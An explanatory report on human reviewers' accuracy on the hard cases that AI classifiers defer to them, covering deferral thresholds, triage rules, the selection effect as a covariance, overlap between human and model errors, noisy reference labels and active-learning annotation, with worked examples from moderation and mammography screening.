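# How accurate human reviewers are on the hardest cases that AI systems defer

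## How AI systems pass cases to human reviewers

Deferral means passing a case to a human reviewer instead of letting an AI system decide it. The system decides the cases where its answer looks reliable and people decide the rest, so nobody has to check everything by hand. Online platforms use deferral to moderate posts, and screening programmes use versions of it to divide scans among radiologists. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1970 papers on classifiers that may decline to answer, including one by C. K. Chow.

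In an advisory system, a person sees the AI's answer and then accepts or overrules it, while in a deferral system either the AI or the person decides each case alone. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to sort the field of joint human and machine decisions. One reason to prefer deferral is that people who receive an AI's second opinion tend to rely on it even when it is wrong, as *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) points out.

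Whether deferral also improves decisions depends on how accurate reviewers are on the cases they receive. The system selects these cases, usually because they are difficult, so a reviewer who gets 95% of ordinary cases right may get far fewer of these right. The selection effect is the difference that this choice of cases makes to a reviewer's accuracy.

### From score to queue

Suppose a forum wants to find hate speech among its messages (the running example in Punzi and colleagues). A classifier, which is a model trained on labeled messages, estimates the probability that each new message is hate speech. Without deferral, the forum uses a single cut-off, say 0.5, and removes every message with an estimate above it.

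With deferral, a classifier needs two cut-offs. In the simplest scheme that *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes, the system answers "no" below the lower cut-off, "yes" above the upper one, and passes everything in between to a person. With cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8, a message that scores 0.05 stays up and one that scores 0.93 comes down, with no person involved. A message that scores 0.6 goes into a queue for a moderator, whose decision stands. The cut-offs are called deferral thresholds, and the messages in the queue make up the deferred set. Developers can add these thresholds to a finished classifier without retraining it, which partly explains why the method is popular.

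Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to people and leaves the system with easier ones, so its accuracy on the cases it keeps usually goes up. Researchers often plot this accuracy against the share of cases the system passed on. The plot doesn't include the reviewers' answers, so if a system avoided all mistakes by passing on every case, the plot wouldn't show how many mistakes the reviewers made.

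Many organisations start from the other end, with a review budget: so many cases a day, or so many hours of reviewers' time. The system then ranks all cases by some score and sends the top of the list until the budget runs out. The threshold is wherever the list happens to stop. (Choosing it well when the budget is tight is a problem of its own.)

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two ways a case can be hard for a model. A case is ambiguous when the information the model has does not settle the answer, as with a message that could be sincere or sarcastic. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data, as with a message full of slang that appeared last week. A moderator who knows the slang will have no trouble with the novel message, but may well find the ambiguous one hard too if what would settle it lies outside the text. Most ordinary classifiers learn only the boundary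 between classes, not what typical training data looked like, so their confidence scores reflect ambiguity but can miss novelty altogether. A system that defers cases with low confidence scores can therefore send reviewers ambiguous cases that they also find hard, while keeping novel cases that they could judge easily.

### Three rules for choosing the cases

Uncertainty-based deferral sends people the cases on which the model is least confident. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studies this method on online comments and measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that a comment is toxic. Uncertainty peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

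In moderation, the common alternative to uncertainty-based deferral is risk-based triage, which ranks cases by *p* and sends reviewers those most likely to be positive (harmful or diseased). Suppose three comments score 0.97, 0.55 and 0.04, and a moderator can review only one. Uncertainty-based deferral sends the comment at 0.55, while risk-based triage sends the one at 0.97, which is probably an obvious insult.

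Uncertainty-based and risk-based rules therefore send reviewers different material. If the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the comments scored 0.6 are toxic, an uncertainty-based queue holds roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. A risk-based queue holds as many toxic comments as the model can find. Positive cases can still be a minority of a risk-based queue when they are rare overall, as in cancer screening.

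Breast screening also uses a softer form of triage, in which the AI's risk score determines how many radiologists read each examination. In MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in mammography screening, the software sent examinations with low and intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

Neither rule uses any information about the reviewer. A learned rule also predicts how well the reviewer will do, and defers a case when the reviewer's expected error is lower than the model's. Madras and colleagues call this learning to defer. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at spotting the kind that lacks pigment. An uncertainty-based rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite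 its uncertainty.

They tested the idea on two real datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of patients, with simulated decision-makers. In one experiment they made the decision-maker unreliable on one group (younger defendants, or male patients) by flipping some of its answers in that group with 30% probability. The learned rule deferred less in that group and more in the other, and the combined system beat both the model alone and the decision-maker alone. The two-cut-off scheme could not have done this, because it uses only the score and so treats a 0.6 the same way in both groups.

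In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used real doctors' judgements of retinal photographs that may show diabetic eye disease. They ranked the images by predicted human error minus predicted model error and gave the algorithm those where the difference was largest. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%. The best split of images between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. Part of that gain came from using the effort the algorithm had freed to have several doctors judge each remaining image, so the result does not show that a single doctor was more accurate than the algorithm on those images.

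The learned rule is expensive because it requires a large set of cases, each with a human answer and a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. In the chest X-ray example that Mozannar and colleagues use, the reference label could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the human answer comes from another radiologist who took no part in that consensus. An organisation without such data can use only the first two rules.

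### Counting right and wrong decisions

A real set of counts makes the measures easier to follow. von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammography*, collected every screening mammogram that the Capital Region of Denmark took between November 2012 and December 2013, one for each of 54,808 women. Two radiologists read each one independently. The reference label came from the national pathology register, which showed who received a breast cancer diagnosis by the next screening or within two years. These are the counts for the first reader, normally the junior of the two:

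| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader called it positive | 379 | 1,560 | 1,939 |
| Reader called it negative | 199 | 52,670 | 52,869 |
| Total | 578 | 54,230 | 54,808 |

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (379 + 52,670) / 54,808, or 96.8%.
- Sensitivity is the share of the positive cases that the reader caught: 379 / 578, or 65.6%.
- Specificity is the share of the negative cases that the reader correctly cleared: 52,670 / 54,230, or 97.1%.
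- Prevalence is the share of positive cases in the set: 578 / 54,808, or 1.05%. It is also called the base rate.

Sensitivity and specificity each describe the reader on one kind of case. Accuracy mixes them in proportions that the prevalence sets:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Because only about 1% of the women have cancer, accuracy here depends almost entirely on how the reader classifies healthy women. This reader missed a third of the cancers, but that barely lowers accuracy.

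### Two meanings of "below base rates"

People sometimes say that reviewers fall "below base rates" on deferred cases, which can mean two things. One is that reviewers are less accurate on these cases than they usually are. A reviewer's usual accuracy is the share of correct decisions on a random sample of all cases. If a moderator gets 95% of such a sample right but only 70% of the deferred cases, their accuracy on deferred cases is 25 percentage points below their usual accuracy.

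The other comparison is with constant-guess accuracy, which is what anyone would score by always giving the most common answer without looking at the case. It depends only on the prevalence. If half of that moderator's deferred comments are toxic, a constant guess is right 50% of the time, so the moderator's 70% is well above the base rate in this sense, even though it is below the base rate in the other sense.

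The Danish radiologist's results show the reverse. In ordinary screening, where no model had selected the cases, the radiologist was right for 96.8% of women. Calling every woman healthy would have been right for 54,230 of 54,808, or 98.9%. The two readers' consensus found more cancers and produced fewer false alarms, but its accuracy works out at 97.4%, which is still lower than calling every woman healthy.

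Guessing that no woman has cancer is no substitute for radiologists, because it misses every cancer. About 1 in 95 of all the women screened had cancer, compared with about 1 in 5 of those the first reader called positive. Accuracy doesn't reflect how informative the first reader's call is, because it counts a false alarm, which leads to further tests, as being as bad as a missed cancer.

When most cases are negative, always guessing "negative" gets every negative right and every positive wrong. Each true positive raises a reviewer's accuracy relative to that guess and each false positive lowers it, so the reviewer is more accurate only if true positives outnumber false positives. The Danish reader had 379 true positives and 1,560 false positives. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that reader would be as accurate as the guess at a prevalence of about 4.2%. In a set where 20% of the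 women had cancer, the reader would be about 91% accurate and the guess 80%.

When positives are rare, scoring below what a reviewer would get by always giving the same answer means little, and sensitivity and specificity are more useful measures. In an uncertainty-based queue with equal numbers of positives and negatives, such a score would mean that the reviewers' decisions are worse than coin flips. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes, which may not be true of human readers.

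### The reviewer who is always right

Much of the technical literature never has to worry about any of this, because it assumes the problem away. Kivlichan and colleagues do so openly. As a simplification, they have the human moderators "act like an oracle" and label every comment correctly. The accuracy of the whole system is then

system accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

where α is the share of cases sent to review and review efficiency is the share of those on which the model would have been wrong. If the model is right on 90% of all cases, and reviewers take a tenth of them, and the model would have got 40% of that tenth wrong, the system reaches 94%.

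Real reviewers make errors, and their error rate on the deferred cases reduces review efficiency by the same amount. If the reviewers in this invented example get 30% of the deferred cases wrong, the system's accuracy is 91%. If they get 45% wrong, it falls to 89.5%, which is worse than no review. Kivlichan and colleagues found that uncertainty-based deferral beat risk-based triage across a range of models and review budgets. Their comparison assumed that moderators are always right, so a deferral rule scored well for finding the model's mistakes and lost nothing for choosing comments that people also get wrong.

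A weaker version of the assumption lets reviewers err, but equally often on every case. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach, in which every deferral carries the same fixed penalty, is the special case of learning to defer where the human's expected loss never varies. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) still use this assumption in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, although they criticise evaluations that rely on a perfect reviewer. Their model predicts whether a river is warm enough to harm salmon. It was right on about 93% of the days that their rule passed to review, because they set the penalty for a missed warm day so high that the rule passed on many days the model had right. A simulated reviewer with 95% accuracy raised the accuracy of the whole system from 92.7% to 93.6%, but one with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. These simulated reviewers were as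 accurate on hard days as on easy ones, and Yu and colleagues concede that real people may differ.

Learned rules let the human be better at some cases than at others, but they still treat performance on a given case as fixed. Mozannar and colleagues, for instance, model the human as a fixed function from a case to an answer, so the rest of the queue and the time of day make no difference. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes existing methods as treating experts as "static oracles", and instead models human accuracy as changing with workload.

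Punzi and colleagues raised the concern that if a model defers only difficult decisions to an expert, the expert may run into the same difficulty. They added that nobody had thoroughly investigated what such models gain when they work with real people. The rest of this report examines how accurate annotators, moderators and radiologists remain on the cases that reach them.

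## Why reviewers do worse on the cases a model finds hard

A reviewer's accuracy can fall on deferred cases even if nothing about the reviewer changes. For example, if a model defers mostly blurred scans, a radiologist who reads every scan with the same care will get a smaller share right than usual, because the radiologist is more likely to misread blurred scans whether or not a model defers them.

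### The selection effect as a covariance

Suppose a reviewer judges every case, including those the AI system decides in practice. Let *h* be 1 when the reviewer is right and 0 when wrong, and let *D* be 1 when the system defers the case and 0 when it doesn't. The reviewer's usual accuracy is E[*h*], the average of *h* over all cases. The reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases is E[*h* | *D* = 1], and the share of cases deferred is P(*D*).

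The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. For *h* and *D* it is

Cov(*h*, *D*) = E[*hD*] − E[*h*] × P(*D*)

The product *hD* is 1 only when the system defers a case and the reviewer gets it right, so E[*hD*] equals P(*D*) × E[*h* | *D* = 1]. Putting that in and dividing by P(*D*) gives

E[*h* | *D* = 1] − E[*h*] = Cov(*h*, *D*) / P(*D*)

The left-hand side is the selection effect. It is negative exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be wrong on a deferred case than on other cases. If the system deferred cases at random, the covariance would be zero and the reviewer would be as accurate on deferred cases as on the rest. The model's own accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so even if the model performs very badly on the cases it defers, the reviewer's accuracy falls only if the reviewer finds those cases harder too.

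Suppose a model is right on 94% of 10,000 cases and reviewers are usually right on 92%. The system defers 500 of these cases. The model would be right on 55% of them, and reviewers are right on 72%.

| | Cases | Model right | Reviewers right, if they judged them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 500 | 275 (55%) | 360 (72%) |
| Kept by the model | 9,500 | 9,125 (96.1%) | 8,840 (93.1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,400 (94%) | 9,200 (92%) |

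Reviewers would get 40 of the 500 deferred cases wrong at their usual error rate, but they get 140 wrong. The 100 extra errors are 1% of all 10,000 cases, so the covariance is −0.01. Dividing this by the deferred share of 0.05 gives a fall in accuracy of 20 percentage points.

Even a weak link between deferral and human error can produce a fall that size. The correlation here (the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1) is only about −0.17, but the deferred set is so small that a hundred extra errors equal a fifth of its cases. If the correlation were the same but a fifth of all cases were deferred, accuracy would fall by about 9 points.

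### What deferral gains

Write *a* for the share of cases deferred, and *h*_D and *m*_D for the accuracy of the reviewers and of the model on the deferred set. If the model decided everything, the deferred cases would contribute *a* × *m*_D to its overall accuracy. Deferral replaces that with *a* × *h*_D and leaves the other cases alone:

system accuracy = model accuracy + *a* × (*h*_D − *m*_D)

In the example, the gain is 0.05 × (0.72 − 0.55), or 0.85 percentage points, which raises the system's accuracy from 94% to 94.85%. Assuming a perfect reviewer would give 0.05 × 0.45, or 2.25 points. (This is the formula of Kivlichan and colleagues from the previous section, with *h*_D set to 1.) A more cautious planner who used the reviewers' usual accuracy of 92% would expect 1.85 points, still more than twice the real gain.

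These reviewers are less accurate than the model overall, but deferring to them helps because the model's accuracy falls by 39 points on the deferred cases, while theirs falls by 20. If they were right on only 50% of those cases, deferring would lower the system's accuracy by a quarter of a point.

The 85 extra correct decisions are also a net figure. Reviewers might correct 145 of the model's 225 errors in the queue and overturn 60 of its 275 correct answers, or they might correct 90 errors and overturn 5 correct answers. Accuracy is the same either way, but the difference may matter to an organisation that has to explain to users why a person reversed a correct decision.

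### What makes a case hard, and for whom

Reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases depends largely on how many of those cases are ambiguous and how many are only new to the model.

Blurred or incomplete input is the most obvious source of ambiguity. When a scan is out of focus, the detail that would settle the diagnosis is missing for both the model and the reviewer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, analysed how people and image classifiers named objects in pictures with 65 kinds and degrees of distortion. Accuracy fell for both as the distortion grew. Under mild distortion, people tended to get the same pictures wrong and often gave the same wrong answer. Several models gave some of those wrong answers too. Under severe distortion, people's errors varied more from person to person. This suggests that a second opinion may add less on slightly degraded images,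 where reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, than on badly degraded ones.

Even when pictures were only mildly distorted, people agreed with each other about which ones were hard much more than models agreed with people. Blur lowers accuracy for both people and models, but it doesn't make them fail on the same pictures.

Missing information can have the same effect outside vision. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compared how well jury consultants and two models predicted which way jurors leaned. The consultants and both models all got a small group of jurors wrong. The paper describes these cases as inherently ambiguous, which is plausible, but three imperfect predictors would all miss some jurors by chance.

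Other cases have no agreed answer. Moderators may read all of a sarcastic comment and still split evenly over whether it is hateful. A classifier trained on their votes learns to score such comments near 0.5, and an uncertainty-based rule then defers them to another moderator, who is no better able to decide than the first group. But human disagreement and model difficulty don't always go together. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that mark short school answers, found no reliable relation between how well human markers agreed on a question and how well the models matched the human marks. Some questions that people marked consistently were hard for the models, particularly when the marker had to piece together the meaning of messy writing.

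Inputs unlike the training data are often easy for people. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared ten people with image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. People correctly named 75% of objects shown only as black silhouettes, while the classifiers averaged 54%. The classifiers are old now, but the mechanism is general. A model that has learned to identify bears mainly by their fur can't use that clue in a silhouette, while a person who knows bears can still recognize the outline.

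The first two causes make the covariance large and negative, because they produce low model confidence and human error on the same cases. Novel inputs move it back towards zero. In the example above, the 500 deferred cases could include 300 blurred or disputed cases, which reviewers get right 60% of the time, and 200 novel ones, which they get right 90% of the time, for the overall accuracy of 72%. If the mix were 400 and 100, the same reviewers would score 66%, even with the same accuracy on each type of case. Confidence scores can miss novelty altogether, so a queue based on uncertainty may well over-represent blurred and disputed cases.

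### How far human and model errors overlap

Counting how often a person and a model are both wrong isn't enough to show shared difficulty, because some overlap arises by chance. A reviewer who is right 92% of the time and an unrelated model that is right 94% of the time will be both right or both wrong on about 87% of cases. Geirhos and his co-authors therefore used a measure that they call error consistency:

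κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two deciders agree on a case here when both get it right or both get it wrong. κ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ was 0.33 between pairs of people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Two different classifiers reached 0.71 with each other. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, far less time than a considered review would take. Newer classifiers seem to share more errors with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from images unlike those found on the web, reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45. Its pictures differ from the earlier ones, so the newer models may not account for all of the rise.

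Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was being deceptive and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three raters. People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. People were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and the published shares imply about 76% on those it got right. If human and Sonnet errors had been independent, both figures would have been about 62.5%. The correlation between human and model errors on the test questions was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a person was still a more independent check than a second model.

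If a deferral rule picked out exactly the questions that Sonnet got wrong, reviewers' accuracy would drop from 62.5% to 36.7%, a selection effect of about −26 points. The system's accuracy would still rise from 65.3% to 78.0%, because every correct human answer would replace a wrong one from the model. Low reviewer accuracy on deferred cases therefore doesn't prove that deferral is failing. It has to be compared with the model's accuracy on the same cases.

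No real rule is that good. When one of Sonnet's right answers was paired with a wrong one, its stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 73% of the time, so a queue built on that confidence will also contain many right answers for people to overturn. On the rough assumption that people's accuracy on a question depends only on whether Sonnet got it right, reviewers beat the model only on sets where the model is right less than about 61% of the time. That isn't far below its overall accuracy, but the rule has to find such a set. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, some with raters who had AI help. Even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone.

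The study's results have limited generality because it kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70% and used crowd workers, not specialists, as raters. How much deferral can help also varies with the task. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of items, which caps how much any deferral rule could improve accuracy there.

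Forecasting shows the same overlap. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's prediction errors were positively correlated with those of language models. Telling a model to focus on factors others might have missed lowered the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Their theory concerns people who take an AI's advice, not deferral, but it shows why the overlap matters. If a person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, the person can be sure of benefiting from the AI without knowing exactly how good it is. If the correlation is positive, the stronger it is, the better the AI or the worse the person must be to guarantee a benefit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from another theoretical model and proposes training AI systems to predict what people miss.

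### Predicting the reviewer's errors

Because the overlap is only partial, a system can do better by estimating the two error rates separately. Raghu and colleagues did this for the retinal photographs from the previous section. One small neural network estimated how likely the diagnostic model was to be wrong on an image, and another estimated how likely doctors were to be wrong. Most training images had no authoritative diagnosis to check the doctors against, so for images that at least two doctors had graded, the researchers split the grades into two groups and trained the second network to predict whether the groups would disagree.

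Doctors had a lower chance of error than the model on only about 5% of the test images, but those images were partly predictable. Ranking images by the estimated difference between the doctors' and the model's chances of error worked better than ranking by the model's uncertainty alone. With that ranking, more images could also be automated safely. The model made no errors on the first 44% of images, compared with 35% in the ranking by uncertainty. Ranking by the true difference, which nobody would know in practice, worked much better still, so the method was limited mainly by how well it predicted who would err.

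Disagreement among doctors is an imperfect measure of error, because doctors who are all misled in the same way agree with each other. Language models' estimates of what people find hard are not an easy substitute. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of the difficulty of test questions with students' results. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and the models' estimates matched each other more closely than they matched the students' results.

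### Cases that look the same to the model

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that, if all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right. This assumes an ideal model that uses all the information in its input. A reviewer can be more accurate than such a model only by knowing something the input leaves out, such as what a doctor learned by examining the patient. Real models also leave some of the information in their input unused, so reviewers can also help by using what the model missed.

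Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give a way to find where this happens. They look for groups of cases that a family of models cannot tell apart. In such a group, the covariance between any of the models' predictions and the true answer is close to zero, so the predictions carry almost no information about which cases are positive. If an expert's judgements still vary with the true answer inside the group, the expert is adding information that the models' predictions lack.

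The study tested this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Over all the X-rays, three radiologists did about as well as the models. For 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight models gave a positive result, so none of them could separate the patients in that group who had atelectasis from those who didn't. The radiologists could do so to some degree. One of them correctly identified 84% of the patients with atelectasis and 43% of those without it.

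Even so, the hospital would gain little, if anything, by handing those 148 X-rays to a radiologist and accepting the answer. The published rates imply that 106 of them were positive, so the models, which answered "yes" every time, were right on 71.6%. By the same arithmetic, two of the radiologists were right on 72.3%, just one X-ray more, and the third on 65.5%, even though all three had real information. Alur and colleagues use the expert's answer as an input to a further prediction, fitted separately within each group, and prove that this can reduce squared error below that of any model in the family. Plain deferral gives up that possible improvement by treating the reviewer's answer as final.

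An uncertainty-based rule might also have missed these X-rays. Eight models that all answer "yes" look like a reason for confidence.

The reference label in this experiment was the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may overstate the accuracy of the three under test. Radiologists who share a habit of reading will agree whether or not they are right. A second experiment avoids this problem by using outcomes that are on record. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had got out. A model working from a list of features, such as the number of people in the photograph, was right 72.2% of the time, and the best-performing set of people was right 67.3% of the time. Among photographs that the model scored nearly the same, people's guesses still correlated with the outcome.

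### When the reference label is wrong

Reviewer accuracy is measured as agreement with a reference label. The difference between agreeing with the label and being correct hardly matters on easy cases. But the labels for deferred cases often come from people who faced the same difficulty as the reviewer, so some apparent reviewer errors are errors in the label.

For a yes-or-no question, let *t* be the reviewer's true accuracy and *r* the accuracy of the reference label. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

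measured accuracy = *t* × *r* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r*)

Suppose the reference is the majority vote of five annotators who, like the reviewer, are each right on 95% of ordinary cases and 70% of deferred ones.

| | Reviewer's true accuracy | Accuracy of the majority vote | Reviewer's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 95% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Deferred cases | 70% | 83.7% | 63.5% |

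The reviewer's true accuracy falls by 25 points, but the measured accuracy falls by about 31. With a single annotator's answer as the reference, the measured accuracy on deferred cases would be 58%. Voting removes nearly all the errors in the reference where annotators are accurate but leaves many where they are not, so the reference is least reliable on the deferred cases.

Errors in the reference labels can also make measured accuracy too high. If the annotators and the reviewer are misled in the same way, the reviewer's mistake matches the reference and counts as correct. Without an outside check, such as a biopsy, no one can tell which effect is larger.

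Comparisons between reviewer and model are somewhat more reliable. If the reference errs independently of both, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the reference's accuracy. With a reference that is right 83.7% of the time, the 17-point gap in the 10,000-case example would appear as about 11.5 points, and the gain from deferral as 0.57 points instead of 0.85. The measured gap is too small, but it still favours the more accurate of the two. Independence is doubtful, though, when the model was trained on labels from the same annotators who supplied the reference. The model may then have learned their errors, which would bias the comparison in its favour.

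Bad labels can also exaggerate shared difficulty. When the reference label is wrong and the reviewer and the model are both right, the study records a shared error. Shi and colleagues required the labels in their datasets to be at least 90% accurate. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, and every answer to those questions counted as an error, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2 between people and model. This worst case would explain about half of the 0.41 they found.

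Raghu and colleagues ran their analysis with two kinds of reference. In their main test set, several doctors had settled each diagnosis by discussion. The second set had only separate grades, so they used half of each image's grades as the reference and the other half as the human answers. The model's measured error rate was 4% on the first set and 10% on the second, where it could also handle a smaller share of images without error. Dividing the work between doctors and the model still beat using either alone. The two sets contained different images, so the second set's noisier labels may not explain the whole difference.

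More careful labelling helps when a case has a factual answer, such as whether a patient had a tumour. If a sarcastic comment splits moderators evenly, a larger panel would only measure the split more precisely. A new reviewer's "accuracy" on that comment is the chance of agreeing with whichever side happened to get one more vote.

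## Annotators' accuracy on uncertain items in dataset labelling

In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which items people label for its training set. A company that has a million unlabelled comments and can afford labels for 5,000 could pick those 5,000 at random. With active learning, it instead has people label a few hundred, trains a classifier on them, has people label the comments the classifier is least certain about, and repeats the cycle until it has all 5,000 labels. The hypothesis behind the method, according to the computer scientist Burr Settles, is that an algorithm will perform better with less data if it chooses its most informative examples.

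The annotators therefore receive much the same items that uncertainty-based deferral would send them. Unlike a moderator's mistake, which affects one post, an annotator's mistake goes into the training data and can change the model's decisions on posts that no person will review.

### The first measurements

Researchers usually tested active learning by simulation. They took a labelled dataset, hid the labels, and revealed each one when the algorithm selected its item. This method assumes that annotators never make mistakes and never slow down. Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) questioned that assumption in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* and studied real annotators.

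Two doctoral students in astrophysics marked names of instruments, celestial objects and similar terms in 1,000 randomly chosen sentences from astronomy abstracts. The researchers then ranked the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them, the order in which an active learner would have requested them. The published tables imply that the students' markings conflicted on about 16.0% of phrases in the top 100 sentences, compared with 13.5% in all 1,000. Nearly all the conflicts were over where a phrase began or ended. The students also tended to spend longer per word on the top sentences.

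These effects are small, and active learning still reduced annotation work overall. In a live run with the same students, the model reached a given score after about 24,000 words of selected text, compared with about 39,000 words of random text. The saving would disappear only if the students took over 60% longer per word on the selected text.

Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008) pointed out that labelling fewer items does not necessarily take less work when some items take longer to label than others. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* (2008) that active learning needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to reach the same accuracy on a task of tagging words with their parts of speech. Difficult items can therefore be a better use of annotators' time even if each takes longer to label, at least when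 people can label them correctly.

Borg, Lennerstad and colleagues (2017), in *On Using Active Learning and Self-Training*, had much more trouble with that condition. They were sorting posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by whether a post discussed the performance of a software component. In each round, one of two researchers labelled the 100 posts nearest the classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from "no" to "yes". After eight rounds, they asked 12 senior software researchers to label 66 posts from near the boundary, with two people labelling each post. The pairs agreed on 37 posts, or 56%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.126.

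Agreement doesn't measure accuracy directly, but if both people in a pair were equally accurate and made independent errors, 56% agreement would mean that each was right about 67% of the time. Nobody labelled a random set of posts for comparison, so some of the difficulty may come from the task itself rather than from how the posts were selected.

The two researchers who had labelled posts all along did no better. After 16 rounds and many discussions, they agreed on 58% of a sample of posts they had already worked through. Each was fairly consistent, with one repeating their own earlier label on 90% of posts and the other on 80%, but they were applying different definitions. For example, one was more willing to include posts about implementation details. In several cases, they gave opposite answers and both felt certain.

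*dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024), a larger and more recent dataset, has reliable reference labels for photographs of 15 kinds of animal that are easy to confuse. Several users of a naturalists' website had confirmed the identifications. Twenty annotators gave over 52,000 answers, about 67% of them correct. In simulated active learning, the photographs chosen for uncertainty had taken annotators almost a second longer on average than randomly chosen ones.

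The extra second suggests that people found the selected photographs harder, but it doesn't show how many more they got wrong. Herde and colleagues did not report annotators' accuracy on them. They trained the model in this experiment on the true labels, so the result shows that active learning beats random selection when every label is right. The dataset has both true and human labels for the same photographs, so researchers could use it to test directly how active learning performs when some labels are wrong.

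### When a language model labels first

In many current projects, a language model labels every item and people review the uncertain ones. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes the usual process, in which a verifier scores how likely each label is to be right and people relabel a selection of items based on those scores. The scores may come from a separate model or from the language model's own confidence. Other projects run several models and send people the items on which the models disagree.

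Reports on these pipelines usually give the accuracy of the finished dataset. Very few give the reviewers' accuracy on the items they received, which is the figure that matters for the selection effect.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report annotators' accuracy on uncertain items in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation*. Three language models classified code files in 277 programming languages, and people reviewed the files on which the models disagreed or had low confidence.

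| Task | Share sent to people | Accuracy on files sent to people | Accuracy on files the models settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the file for web development? | 6.7% | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| Which of five web categories? | 33.3% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Which category outside those five? | 67.2% | 96.0% | 83.6% |

Reviewers did well on the files that were hard for the models. That fits the distinction between ambiguous and novel cases, since an obscure programming language may be hard for a model, but a developer can look it up. The reviewers also saw each model's reasoning. But the table compares people on one set of files with models on another, so it can't show whether people were less accurate than usual. In the last row, the two accuracies should combine to about 92%, but the published total is 85.5%, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

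Studies more often treat the reviewer's answer as the truth. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to help build reference data from clinical trial plans. Experts confirmed the model's answer on 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence and on all 24 items in a random sample. These figures give the model's accuracy if the experts were always right, but they don't measure how often the experts were right. The harder items were also checked less thoroughly, because only one of the two experts reviewed each low-confidence item, while both reviewed every random item.

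In *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026), five people labelled all 470 comments in a set of peer reviews without seeing any model's answer. Where three language models were unanimous, their label matched the human majority on 95.8% of comments. Where the models split, which the published rates imply was on about 70 comments, the models' label matched on 56.5%. A pipeline that sent people the comments on which the models split would catch many of the models' errors. Na and Kim don't report how often the five people agreed with one another on those comments. Across the whole set, all five agreed on 75%.

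The best evidence on that question comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science papers with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. For each task, the crowd workers labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Disagreement among the workers was 14 percentage points higher on the texts where the models agreed least. The researchers measured disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of workers who answered "yes". This is roughly the chance that two randomly picked workers give different answers.

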